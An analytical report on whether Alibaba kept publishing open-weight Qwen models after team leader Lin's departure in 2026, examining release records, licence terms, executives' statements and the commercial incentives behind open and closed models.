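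Launch-day support continued. In August 2026, before Liu's appointment, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview of the design planned for Qwen4. As with the launch of Qwen3-Next, outside software had to handle an unfamiliar design. The chipmaker NVIDIA offered "best-effort Day 0 functional support" through three programs, including vLLM, meaning the model should run on the first day, though perhaps not at its best speed. Developers could also try the model on Hugging Face through a free shared connection that ran on four NVIDIA processors. Each user could send about 15 requests a minute, and the service was due to close once interest in the launch faded.

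Five months after Lin left, outside companies still supported a new Qwen design almost immediately. This is fairly strong evidence that launch-day support did not depend on Lin. The companies had their own reasons to provide it, since NVIDIA sells more processors if popular models run well on them, and hosting companies need new models to offer. It is harder to tell from a successful launch whether Qwen still responded to bug reports as well, or chose model sizes with outside developers in mind.

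### Social media as evidence

Five of the seven people in the table worked on Qwen or for a company that hosts its models. They knew more than most about Lin's work, so their opinions deserve some weight, but they also had reasons to be generous in public. Lin's colleagues were losing a leader they liked, during a dispute with management. People at the hosting companies might want to work with him again, and LatePost reported that several investors and large companies had already approached him about a new job or a start-up.

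Replies to a farewell post also tend to come from admirers. People who admired Lin had an obvious reason to comment, while those who had never heard of him or preferred another model would mostly have scrolled past. Critics tend to hold back when someone is saying goodbye. The 700 comments therefore show that Lin had many admirers, but not what the average Qwen user thought.

The likes are even harder to interpret, because liking a post takes little effort and people can do it without ever having used Qwen. A developer could also thank Lin and keep using the same model. What developers downloaded and built in the following months is the evidence needed to tell whether they switched to other models.

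The Hacker News discussion is somewhat better evidence, because its participants were not writing to Lin. It had 624 points, the site's measure of users' votes, after 14 hours. Only one of about two dozen threads began by thanking Lin, and few participants mentioned Lin's work with outsiders. Many threads were about how well Qwen3.5 worked. One user called the 35-billion-parameter version the most capable programming model of its size they had tested, while another found the new model "pretty bad". The longest thread began with a question about why no American laboratory had hired the researchers, then turned into an argument about immigration enforcement in the United States and life in China.

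One participant found it funny to hear that AI was "dead without (these specific) people" after hearing so often that AI would replace people. Another replied that people were asking only what the exits meant for Qwen. Latent Space's *Anthropic @ $19B ARR, Qwen team leaves* (2026), an issue of a newsletter for AI engineers, summed up the news of 2 and 3 March as "a quiet day" after checking 544 accounts on X and 12 Reddit forums. It put the Qwen exits in its headline but judged that the most consequential news was probably the growth of Anthropic's annualised revenue to $19 billion.

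An AI executive at ByteDance, a competitor, also praised Lin, describing him to 36Kr as "at least a USD 100 million talent", according to KrASIA. The executive had less reason than a partner to flatter Qwen, but the figure was a personal opinion about what Lin might be worth to an employer and is weak evidence of how much outside developers depended on him.

Willison, one of the worried developers, had raised the possibility that Qwen3.5 would be the team's last model, but the team released more and he kept using them. In later posts, he described trying a 16.8-gigabyte compressed version of Qwen3.6-27B, from the next generation. Later in 2026, he was delighted to find that Qwen 3.8 27B, running on his laptop, could interpret and modify the raw weights of another model.

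But developers' affection alone would not have kept Qwen going. Jia Yangqing, a former Alibaba executive who had moved to NVIDIA, responded to the exits by citing RethinkDB, an open-source database that shut down in 2016 even though developers loved it and its technology was excellent. Recode China AI quoted Jia as saying companies find it "genuinely hard" to balance open source with business. Jia had no inside knowledge of a conflict at Qwen and called the idea "pure speculation", but thought it would be unusual if there had been none.

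## Whether Alibaba would stop releasing open weights: the fear and the company's answer

The tension Jia described between open source and business was the main reason to fear that Alibaba would stop publishing Qwen's weights. Free weights can reduce sales of its own API. Eddie Wu promised on 5 March that Alibaba would keep its open-source strategy, and the company had commercial reasons to do so. But press accounts of his promise give no details of which models would stay open, how soon Alibaba would publish them or under what licence. Alibaba could therefore keep the promise while publishing much less, which made a gradual retreat more likely than a sudden stop.

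### The warnings of 4 March

VentureBeat gave the bluntest warning on the day of Lin's announcement. It advised anyone who valued Qwen's open-source work to "download and preserve the models now, while you still can", because the circumstances of the exits were unclear. The advice is quoted in *Key Qwen AI Team Members Depart Alibaba Following Latest Open-Source Model Release*, a summary on the news aggregator Feedbagel.

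The advice was sensible but somewhat alarmist. Even if Alibaba deleted its files, others could republish their copies under Apache 2.0. Popular models were therefore unlikely to disappear, though a rarely used version might. The greater danger was that Alibaba would release no new open models, because old ones become less useful as competitors release better ones.

The same day, Recode China AI predicted more cautiously that Alibaba would not "pivot to closed-source immediately" but would "almost certainly invest less in open-source efforts going forward". It argued that almost every major American laboratory had already moved towards closed models to recover its spending on infrastructure. Open models bring goodwill but earn less than an API. Chinese laboratories would face the same choice as competition grew, and others might copy Alibaba because it led open-source AI in China.

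The two forecasts need different evidence. If Alibaba had stopped publishing weights, it would have been obvious within months, but lower investment is harder to see. Offering a wide range of sizes means training and testing extra models, and a company could cut back on this while still publishing something every few months. Companies also rarely disclose what they spend on open models, so outsiders have to judge from the releases.

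Recode China AI also suggested that Alibaba had changed how it judged the team. It guessed that the old targets were downloads on Hugging Face and the number of derivatives, which a team can raise by giving good models away. Now management wanted Qwen to help sell services to businesses and to make the consumer app succeed. LatePost's sources described similar pressure. According to LatePost's account in Geopolitechs, Alibaba saw its open-source contributions as a means to commercial goals such as cloud sales and a "super AI app". If that is right, support for open weights depended on whether executives thought releasing them helped the business.

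### What free weights cost Alibaba

CnTechPost's *Alibaba's top AI scientist resigns as Qwen team faces restructuring* (2026) reported that some Alibaba executives kept reassessing the commercial value of the open models and worried about lost API revenue.

Suppose a company uses a Qwen model to sort customer emails and sends it a billion tokens a month. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) gives the price of a flagship from later in 2026 as $1.50 per million input tokens. At that price, the company would pay Alibaba $1,500 a month, plus a charge for output. If the weights were public, the company could run the model on its own servers or pay a hosting company such as Hyperbolic, and Alibaba might earn nothing either way. Hosting companies can charge less than Alibaba and still make a profit because they don't have to recover the cost of training.

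On the other hand, some people who try a free model later become customers of Alibaba Cloud. Ignoring the cost of preparing the release, Alibaba gains from publishing a model if

new cloud customers × profit from each > lost API customers × profit from each

For example, if a cloud customer brought $5,000 of profit a month and an API customer $1,000 (both invented figures), Alibaba would make more money as long as it gained more than one cloud customer for every five API customers it lost. Alibaba would have trouble finding the real figures because it cannot easily tell which cloud customers a free model attracted. KrASIA made the same point about Meta, which spent billions of dollars on its open Llama models without any return easily identifiable in its accounts.

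The balance probably depends on the model's size. Few customers would pay much for API access to a model that runs on a phone, so Alibaba loses little by giving it away. Most of the money is in flagships, since companies pay for the best answers and few own the hardware to run such models. Alibaba already kept its flagships closed, which fitted this reasoning. Commercial pressure would therefore be more likely to close the larger open models than to end open releases altogether.

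Alibaba could also delay its open-weight releases. A new model's API brings in the most revenue in its first months, before competitors overtake it. The company could sell access during that time and publish the weights afterwards, when it had less revenue to lose. Developers would still get an open model, but an older one.

Larger models usually cost more to train because they need more computing power, and Qwen's staff were already short of it. Qwen3-Max, a flagship whose development Lin led, had more than 1 trillion parameters, according to Lahiri's *Alibaba Expands Qwen AI Push, Rejects 'Collective Resignation' Claims* (2026). Qwen4-Max, which followed in November, has 2.4 trillion. Recode China AI expected the consumer app to take still more computing power, because answering users requires computation that Alibaba could otherwise use for research. KrASIA noted that Alibaba was trying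 to build leading flagships and stay ahead in open models with a fairly small team. If it could not do both, it would probably protect the flagships, on which its cloud sales depended.

Competition added to the pressure from ByteDance, which kept its main models closed and whose cloud business, Volcano Engine, was taking AI customers from Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba had also spent 3 billion yuan promoting the Qwen app over the Lunar New Year without catching up with ByteDance's Doubao, which KrASIA put at nearly 200 million daily users. An Alibaba executive could reasonably conclude that a company does not need open weights to win cloud customers. But closed models may not be why ByteDance was winning them, because it also had a far more popular app and many times more people working on its models.

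### The comparison with open-source software

Jia cited the failure of RethinkDB, but he also named Databricks, which sells data-processing services, and Redis Labs, which sells a database, as companies that had built good businesses on open-source programs. Customers of such companies can usually get the basic program for free, but many pay for someone to run it reliably. Alibaba was better placed than RethinkDB to sell such a service because it already had a large cloud business and did not depend on Qwen for its survival.

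The comparison is less encouraging on costs. Outside programmers can save a database company work by contributing code. Outsiders who use Qwen report faults and build derivatives, but Alibaba still has to pay for each new training run.

A cloud company may also be a difficult place for a research team. Feng argued that cloud businesses concentrate on delivery, keeping their machines busy and making money, whereas researchers need computing power for experiments that may fail. This plausibly explains why Alibaba's paying customers could get processors more easily than its own model builders. It also means that the cloud business, which was Alibaba's best reason to publish models, competed for the resources needed to make them.

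### What management told the staff

At the all-hands meeting on 4 March, Eddie Wu, Zhou Jingren and Jiang Fang repeatedly called Qwen's foundation model (the large general-purpose model on which Alibaba builds its products) the whole group's top priority. They said Alibaba would coordinate models and infrastructure at group level and told staff, "We must surpass the competition," according to Geopolitechs' translation of 36Kr's report.

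Each of the three also dealt with a particular complaint:

- Wu apologised for how poorly management had communicated about the limits on computing power and insisted that Qwen had always been his first priority, according to Recode China AI.
- Zhou said that a broader plan for resources was under way, but gave no details. He also hinted that he had been marginalised within the company himself.
- Jiang said that the reorganisation would bring in more people and resources.

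These answers responded reasonably to the staff's fear of losing people and processors, but they did less to reassure outside developers. Neither 36Kr nor Recode China AI reported any promise about open weights, and extra resources for Qwen would not guarantee open releases. A company trying to surpass its competitors might well use the new processors for closed flagship models.

One argument for continuity was that the executive said to be behind the open-source strategy was staying. Zhou's hint also weakens that argument, because if other executives were overruling him on resources, he might not be able to protect the strategy either.

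### Wu's letter of 5 March

Wu addressed open source the next day in a letter to all staff. According to the English summary of the letter in *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM* (2026), a news report from the municipal government of Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, the company would "continue to adhere to its open-source model strategy". CnTechPost also wrote that Alibaba would adhere to the strategy.

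The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him* made the promise sound stronger by saying that the company planned to "double down on open source", which is the news site's own phrase. It implies that Alibaba would do more than before, but both of the other reports say only that the company would adhere to its strategy, so it is safer to hold Alibaba only to that.

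Even the weaker promise was useful to developers, because Wu could have confirmed Lin's departure without mentioning open source. He made the promise in writing and the press reported it within hours, so a sudden change of policy would have embarrassed him. But he was writing to calm worried staff during a crisis, when almost any chief executive would say the strategy had not changed.

The letter also announced what The Decoder calls the Foundation Model Task Force and the Hangzhou report calls a "foundation model support group". Eddie Wu would coordinate it with Wu Zeming, the group's chief technology officer, and Zhou Jingren. Pan and Chen reported that it would mobilise resources from across Alibaba to develop models. This was a practical answer to the complaints at the meeting, because a laboratory inside the cloud division must compete with other divisions for processors and staff, and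 Eddie Wu, as chief executive, can settle such disputes. Zhou would continue to run Tongyi Lab and its existing projects.

However, the task force had no announced duty to publish weights. Its members had to weigh outside developers' wishes against cloud revenue, and Lin, who had spoken for those developers inside the company, had left. The Decoder quoted Wu as writing, "Advancing foundation models is a core strategic priority for our future," a priority he could pursue with open or closed models.

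Wu promised to increase spending on AI R&D and to recruit more people, but press reports of the letter give no amount. Alibaba's earlier pledge of about $53 billion covered three years of spending on cloud and AI hardware, according to the Shanghai municipal government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025), so it doesn't show how much the Qwen team would get. Alibaba Cloud employees expected Lin's exit to do some short-term damage but thought continued investment would limit it in the long run, according to a summary of Caixin Global's profile of Lin.

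A few days later, Lahiri reported on 9 March, Alibaba also said that it did not judge the Qwen base model team by commercial measures such as daily active users, and that the team's goal was to push the limits of machine intelligence. This contradicts the idea that sales targets had driven people out. But daily active users measure the app's success, and executives were reportedly worried about API revenue. Alibaba's account of the team's targets could be true even if its executives were still asking whether free models were costing too much.

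### Reasons for Alibaba to keep publishing

Alibaba had favoured open models since before ChatGPT drew wide interest to them. In November 2022 it launched ModelScope, a model-sharing site, with nearly 400 models from its DAMO Academy, according to Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, an interview with Zhou Jingren. It began publishing Qwen models in August 2023. Openness was therefore a company policy that covered far more than Lin's own projects.

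The usual commercial explanation is that Alibaba gives away Qwen models to sell cloud services. ARPU's *Why Alibaba Is Giving Away Its Advanced AI Models for Free* compares this with selling razors cheaply to make money on the blades. A university or business tries a free Qwen model, builds something useful with it and then needs servers, storage and technical support. KrASIA reported that some organisations did buy such services from Alibaba Cloud, though it gave no number.

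Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, made a similar argument at a summit in Dubai a month before the resignations. Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026) describes how he distinguished companies that only make models, which struggle to earn money from open ones, from "full-stack" companies, which also sell the computing services around them. Tsai had an interest in presenting Alibaba's strategy as profitable, but he spoke before anyone had to reassure developers about Lin, so his remarks are better evidence of what the leadership believed than a statement from the week of the crisis.

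The Apache 2.0 licence weakens the razor comparison because it lets Amazon, Microsoft or a small hosting company sell access to Qwen without paying Alibaba. An American start-up that likes Qwen may never open an Alibaba Cloud account. The argument is probably stronger in China and other Asian markets, where Alibaba Cloud is an obvious choice, than in the countries where many of Lin's admirers lived.

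Competition among open models was a better reason to expect new releases. If Alibaba closed a model that was no better than a free one from DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, customers could switch. Recode China AI thought this was perhaps the strongest check on a wider move away from open models. It also said that Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai had challenged Qwen in the previous six months. Alibaba's engineers had already cancelled their Lunar New Year holidays once to catch up with a competitor, after DeepSeek released an efficient model in January 2025, according to an account by Tsai that ARPU retells.

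But competition from free models only discourages Alibaba from closing models that are no better than the free ones. If a Qwen flagship were clearly ahead, customers would have a reason to pay for it and Alibaba a reason to keep it closed. The competition would also weaken if DeepSeek stopped releasing open weights.

A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) in April added political and cultural reasons for keeping models open. Open models had helped AI spread through the Chinese economy, the government had come to support them, and Chinese technology companies were famously unwilling to pay for software. The commentary argued that giving up the strategy could hurt China more than keeping it. It also cited a partner at the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who estimated that about 80% of the companies that pitched to the firm and used open-source AI were using Chinese models. That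 shows strong demand for Chinese open models abroad, though the figure covers only start-ups seeking money from one firm and does not show how many chose Qwen. Alibaba also has less incentive to act for the benefit of China as a whole, since it would pay for the training while its competitors shared the gains.

Together, these arguments made a complete stop unlikely. They were strongest for small and medium-sized models, whose release cost Alibaba few API sales and kept Qwen popular with developers. Alibaba also wanted small models for its own phone apps and AI glasses, so it would have trained some anyway. The arguments were much weaker for flagship models. Within about a month, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba was leaning towards closed models under Zhou, according to AI Directory's *Alibaba shifts AI focus to paid models over open source Qwen*. The report suggests that Zhou's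 staying was a weaker safeguard for open weights than it had seemed in March.

### How to test the predictions

The table shows what Alibaba was doing when Wu promised to keep to the strategy, which is the only baseline for testing that promise. It also lists the results that would favour each side.

| What to check | Early March 2026 | Result that would support the fear | Result that would support Wu |
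|---|---|---|---|
| Models with open weights | Many sizes, the largest Qwen3.5 model an 807-gigabyte file | Only small or specialised models | A similar range in later generations |
| Licence | Usually Apache 2.0 | New limits on commercial use | Apache 2.0 or similar terms |
| Time to publication | Small Qwen3.5 models about two weeks after the first Qwen3.5 release | Many months after the API version | A few weeks |
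| Developers' use | More than 200,000 derivatives | Developers build mostly on other models | Qwen keeps its share of new derivatives |
| Staff | Slightly more than 100 core members | More senior people leave and new models come late | The team stays and releases continue on time |

The 807-gigabyte model has roughly 400 billion parameters if each takes two bytes. It is a better test of whether Alibaba was retreating from open weights than the flagships are, because Alibaba was already keeping flagships closed. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max without open weights in November, which was consistent with the policy KrASIA had described in March. Stan, however, contrasted Qwen4-Max with earlier Qwen flagships whose weights were open. A closed flagship is evidence of a retreat only if Alibaba had opened comparable ones before.

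The number of releases is a poor measure of Alibaba's commitment to open weights. Alibaba had published 400-odd Qwen models by March 2026, about 13 a month, but a company can raise that count by releasing the same model in several sizes and compressed formats. Developers care more about whether Alibaba still releases the best model they can run.

A company can publish weights and still restrict their use, so licences need a separate check. In September 2026, for example, Alibaba replaced Apache 2.0 with another licence on an open image model, as the French site Developpez.com reported in *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1*. A hobbyist may not notice such a change, but it can matter as much as the weights themselves to a start-up that wants to sell a product built on the model.

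Total downloads are also misleading because a running total cannot fall. Even if every developer had switched to another model on 5 March, Qwen's total would have stayed above a billion. New downloads and new derivatives, compared with those of competing models, are better evidence of whether developers stayed.

The unnamed investor predicted a delay of six months to a year if the group really left, but only some of its members did. Alibaba had not published a schedule for later models, so the fairest test of the prediction is whether the next generations took much longer to arrive than the earlier ones. A delay could also result from the shortage of processors that had already slowed the team under Lin.

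## What Alibaba released openly and what it kept closed, March to December 2026

Alibaba kept publishing Qwen's weights after Lin left, but it opened fewer models than before and put stricter licences on some of them. In the spring it withheld the weights of kinds of model that it had previously opened. In August it opened a Max flagship, which it had never done while Lin led the team. In November it kept the next flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed, and on 4 December it opened a smaller Qwen4 model.

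Alibaba was already selling a closed flagship model in September 2025, so the exits cannot explain why it began keeping its best models closed. They may have contributed to the narrower range of open models afterwards, but commercial pressure and competition explain more of the change.

### The release record

Qwen's GitHub log of open releases, which runs from September 2025 to mid-August 2026, is the best source for the dates, but it leaves out closed models. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026), a newsletter post of 9 April, reported that Alibaba had released three closed models within three days the week before: an upgraded image generator, followed by Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus.

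In the names below, "35B-A3B" means a model has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Some sizes are missing because Alibaba does not usually disclose them for its commercial models, according to Alibaba Cloud's product documentation.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Parameters | Weights and licence | Was the predecessor open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 April | Qwen3.5-Omni | Not disclosed | Closed | Yes |
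| About 1 April | Qwen3.6-Plus | Not disclosed | Closed | Probably |
| 16 April | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | Open, Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| 22 April | Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | Open, Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Spring | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Not disclosed | Closed | No |
| May | Qwen3.7-Max | Not disclosed | Closed | No |
| By August | Qwen3.7-Plus | 397 billion | Closed | No |
| 12 August | Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Open, Qwen3.8-Max licence | No |
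| 14 August | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | Open, Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| 26 August | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | Open, Qwen Community License | Yes |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | Closed | Yes |
| 4 December | Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion | Open, Apache 2.0 | Yes |

NVIDIA's software catalogue page *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* lists the first of the April models under the Apache 2.0 licence. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) gives the same licence for Qwen's earlier open models in general, a group that would include Qwen3.6-27B.

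Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles sound and images as well as text, although it had published those of the previous model, Qwen3-Omni, in September 2025. A developer who had built a voice assistant on Qwen3-Omni could keep running it on a private server, but had to send users' recordings to Alibaba to use the new model. Jordamøn also noticed that newer versions of Alibaba's image and video models were available on Civitai, a commercial site for creative work, but missing from Hugging Face.

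Keeping the Plus models closed probably mattered more to companies. Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, wrote that Qwen3.7-Plus has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion for each token. The largest open Qwen3.5 model, the 807-gigabyte file available when Lin left, has the same figures. Alibaba had opened that model first, on 16 February, and Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* presented it as the start of the new generation. Qwen's log lists no later open model of that size and no Qwen3.7 model of any size. The developer site BestHub confirmed that Qwen3.6-Plus was available only through the API.

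A company that had bought hardware for the 397-billion-parameter model in February therefore had no open successor of that size. In August it could choose between a model six times as large and one about a third as large. Alibaba became less open after Wu's promise, judged by its largest model below the flagships.

Alibaba also went almost four months, from 22 April to 12 August, without adding an open model to the log. During that time, Alibaba Cloud announced a new model, Qwen3.7-Max, at a summit in Hangzhou and said it had worked for 35 hours without human help in one internal trial. Developers who wanted their own copy of the latest Qwen had to wait for the generation after Qwen3.7.

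### The range of sizes

Alibaba released far fewer model sizes openly after Qwen3.5. The table covers the main series and omits specialised models, such as those for images and speech.

| Generation | Period of open releases | Open sizes | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 16 February to 2 March | 8 | 0.8 billion | 397 billion |
| Qwen3.6 | 16 to 22 April | 2 | 27 billion | 35 billion |
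| Qwen3.7 | None | 0 | | |
| Qwen3.8 | 12 to 26 August | 3 | 27 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| Qwen4, so far | 4 December | 1 | 35 billion | 35 billion |

Alibaba released all eight Qwen3.5 sizes within two weeks. The last four, for phones and other small devices, came out the day before Lin resigned, and none of the later open models in the table is nearly as small. Developers could still use the small Qwen3.5 models, but those who had built a phone app on the 2-billion-parameter model had no newer version to move to.

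Some developers had noticed the change by August. In *Qwen3.8-2.4T*, a discussion that Philpax started on Hacker News, one participant said they had thought Alibaba was giving up on models for home computers. Another replied that the company was "slowing down, but not completely out of the small model game". A third complained that Alibaba offered nothing between models that fit on a gaming graphics card and models too large for ordinary people to host, and suspected the company wanted to protect API sales.

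Two weeks later, Alibaba partly filled that gap with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026) announced the release for 11 p.m. Beijing time on 26 August. The model uses only 6 billion parameters for each token, so it needs little computation for its size. Another 51 billion parameters form a table of stored values for short fragments of text. Alibaba says these are easier to keep outside the AI processor's scarce memory.

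The download is about 360 gigabytes, according to DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 180 billion parameters, which suggests that the advertised 125 billion excludes the extra 51 billion. Flash-Next is too big for most home computers unless someone compresses it heavily.

Qwen4-35B-A3B is similar in this respect. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for developers to run on their own machines. Hugging Face lists it at 57 billion parameters. *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* (Faisal, 2026) attributes about 20.5 billion of them to the same kind of table. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 114 gigabytes. Compressing them to half a byte each would reduce this to about 29 gigabytes, which a well-equipped laptop can hold.

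Qwen's page for the model gives its licence as Apache 2.0, so Alibaba was still using the permissive licence in December. Faisal also reported that the Qwen team planned to release more Qwen4 models openly. The single size in the table may therefore be only the first, since Alibaba had launched Qwen4 less than three weeks earlier.

When Alibaba released open weights, it usually did so quickly. The weights of Qwen3.8-Max came out nine days after the API version, and those of Qwen3.8-27B two days later. The first open Qwen4 model came out 18 days after Qwen4-Max. Developers waited slightly longer than they had for the Qwen3.5 generation, which started with open weights on its first day, but the delays were far shorter than the many months that would have made the open models out of date.

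### Closed flagships before the exits

Stan wrote that Alibaba was keeping Qwen4-Max closed "unlike earlier Qwen flagships". This is true only of the previous one, Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen wrote in its description of the downloadable Qwen3.8-Max that this generation brought a Max-class model to open release "for the first time", so all the earlier Max models were closed, including those Alibaba launched while Lin was in charge.

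The best-documented example is Qwen3-Max. A December 2025 copy of Alibaba Cloud's documentation lists a version dated 23 September 2025 and describes it as the best-performing model in the series. It groups the model with the commercial ones, which have "the latest capabilities and improvements" compared with the open versions. The developer platform 21CTO had already described the preview as closed-source in *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3‑Max‑Preview*. Lin led the model's development, so Alibaba was already withholding its best work under his leadership.

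Alibaba also kept some specialised models closed in that period, so it was already deciding model by model what to release openly. In the same month that it opened Qwen3-Next, it introduced a speech recogniser, Qwen3-ASR-Flash. Developers could use it through Alibaba's API and try it on Hugging Face, according to Alibaba Cloud's announcement.

Stan's comparison would be more accurate if "flagship" meant the largest model at the start of a generation. In February 2026, the first Qwen3.5 model that Alibaba released openly had 397 billion parameters and was the largest in that launch. A developer who remembered that release could reasonably see Qwen4-Max as a break with custom. By the more common meaning of "flagship", the open release of Qwen3.8-Max in August was the exception, and Alibaba went back to keeping its flagship closed in November.

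### The Qwen3.8-Max licence

Alibaba began selling access to Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and promised to publish the weights the following week, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers* (Zhang, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. It published the weights on 12 August under the technical name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

The free version can do less than the one Alibaba sells through its API. It accepts only text, and users cannot turn off the long reasoning it produces before each answer, while the API version also accepts images and can answer quickly without the reasoning. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported that the free version also cannot take in a million tokens at once, as the API version can. Qwen says, however, that users can extend the free version's limit from about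 262,000 tokens to just over a million.

Alibaba replaced Apache 2.0 with a new licence for this model. Anyone may use and modify it without payment, but two conditions apply to large businesses:

- A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model, according to the article in The Batch.
- A company that sells access to the model, or sells an AI assistant for coding or office work, needs a separate licence if its revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 consecutive months. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) adds that the rule exempts internal use and some single-purpose tools.

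Forkast found no geographical restrictions, so the conditions are the same for companies in the United States and China.

Suppose a hosting company's entire business is selling access to Qwen3.8-Max. It earns $2 million in June, $4 million a month from July to December, and $5 million a month from January to May. Its revenue over those 12 months is

2 + (6 × 4) + (5 × 5) = $51 million

The company therefore needs a separate licence, even if it earned far less than $50 million in the calendar year. Its revenue of $5 million a month is well below $20 million, so it doesn't yet have to credit the model on that basis.

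An insurer with $2 billion in annual revenue could use Qwen3.8-Max to help its staff summarise claims without asking Alibaba, because that is internal use. A small hosting company with $10 million in annual revenue could also sell access to the model without asking. But a large company that sells a programming assistant, as Cursor does, would need Alibaba's agreement to build it on the model.

Some cases are less clear because published accounts differ on which revenue counts towards the threshold. The article in The Batch implies that a hosting company earning $60 million a year, with only $3 million of that from Qwen, needs no separate licence, because the article applies the threshold to services built on Qwen3.8-Max. The cloud company Vercel tells its customers that the threshold applies to model providers "earning more than 50 million US dollars", which would include the hosting company.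 eWeek and Forkast refer to "aggregate revenue", which also suggests that all of the hosting company's income counts.

The hosting condition mainly protects Alibaba's API business. Alibaba charged customers outside China $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8-Max. A large cloud company that wants to undercut those prices must first reach an agreement with Alibaba, which Apache 2.0 would not have required.

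eWeek argued that Alibaba was using the free 27-billion-parameter model to attract developers, who would later need the larger one and eventually have to pay for it. This may work for some start-ups, but Forkast pointed out that a successful company could instead switch to another open model. The licence then earns Alibaba nothing and may cost it a well-known user.

### Stricter terms for a smaller model

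The licence for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is stricter than the reported terms for Qwen3.8-Max, although the model is much smaller. Qwen's page for the model lists the Qwen Community License 1.0. The published text of that licence sets no revenue threshold in its rule on hosting companies and work assistants, so even a very small hosting business needs a separate licence before it takes its first paying customer.

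The rule also covers more than hosting. If a company or any of its affiliates sells access to AI models, it needs a separate licence to use Flash-Next for "any commercial purpose" other than internal work. A large cloud company therefore could not put the model into an online game without Alibaba's permission, but a games studio with no such business could. Work counts as internal only if the company does not make the model's output available to outsiders.

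Alibaba left room for many ordinary products. The licence doesn't count translation tools, shopping assistants, or AI features in products with another main purpose as work assistants. It also doesn't count a service as a hosting company if it only passes requests to models hosted by others. The text gives an email address for questions but no price for the separate licence, so a company can't tell from it whether Alibaba would charge a fixed fee or a share of revenue.

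Constantin argued that the licence might also disqualify Flash-Next from an exemption in the European Union's AI Act that frees makers of open-source models from some documentation duties. One of the first discussions on the model's Hugging Face page was titled "Why isn't it Apache 2.0 licensed?" The 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, which is nearly the same size, came out before the exits, when Apache 2.0 was the usual licence.

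Alibaba may have set stricter terms for Flash-Next because it is so cheap to run. Alibaba listed its own hosted version at $0.16 per million input tokens, less than a tenth of the price of Qwen3.8-Max. Many small hosting companies could have competed at that price. Far fewer could afford the hardware for a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, so Alibaba had less need to restrict the larger model.

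Alibaba had departed from Apache 2.0 before the two licences of August. The original Qwen licence allowed free commercial use up to 100 million active users, according to a reply to tranhoangnguyen03 in the Hugging Face discussion *License details?*. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of software licences, has the text of a later Qwen agreement with its own rules on attribution. Alibaba wrote both while Lin was at the company. The August licences were therefore a partial return to an older practice, though their rules against competing hosts were a greater restriction for developers used to Apache 2.0.

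Alibaba's Chinese competitors had also tightened their terms. BestHub reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 required a prominent credit above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, the same thresholds Alibaba later used. MiniMax went further, requiring written permission for any commercial use of its M2.7 model. These changes make it less likely that Lin's absence was the main reason for Alibaba's new licences.

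### What caused the changes

The timing gives some support to those who blamed the exits. Less than four weeks after Lin's last day, Alibaba released Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus without weights. His team must have done much of the work on them before he left, but a company can decide shortly before a launch whether to publish weights. Lin might have argued for publishing them if he had still been there.

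However, the exits and the closures could have had the same cause. In early March, some people at Alibaba were already questioning whether free models hurt API sales. If that concern led the company to reorganise the team and withhold the new models, the closures would have followed Lin's exit without resulting from it. The release record doesn't show which explanation is right, because Alibaba changed its managers, organisation and commercial goals at about the same time.

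Revenue is a good explanation for much of what Alibaba released and what it kept closed. It explains why Alibaba kept the Plus models closed, since they are good enough to sell and small enough that many outside companies could host them. It also explains why the free version of Qwen3.8-Max has fewer features and why the new licences restrict hosting. But a company concerned only with API sales would hardly have given away its best model in August, nine days after starting to sell it.

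Investors do not seem to have objected to Alibaba opening its flagship model. Forkast reported that the company's shares rose 7% in Hong Kong and 4.5% in New York on the release. It gave no figures for the wider market, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of open weights, just as the fall on 4 March was weak evidence of what they thought of Lin. The rise does show that the release did not set off a large sell-off.

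Model size explains much less of Alibaba's choices. The company published the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 model that hardly anyone can run, but withheld the much smaller Qwen3.7-Plus. vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a guide to hosting the larger model, says that a version with one byte per parameter needs 2,325 gibibytes of memory (about 2.5 terabytes) and 16 high-end processors. Alibaba also made opposite decisions about Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max, which both have 2.4 trillion parameters.

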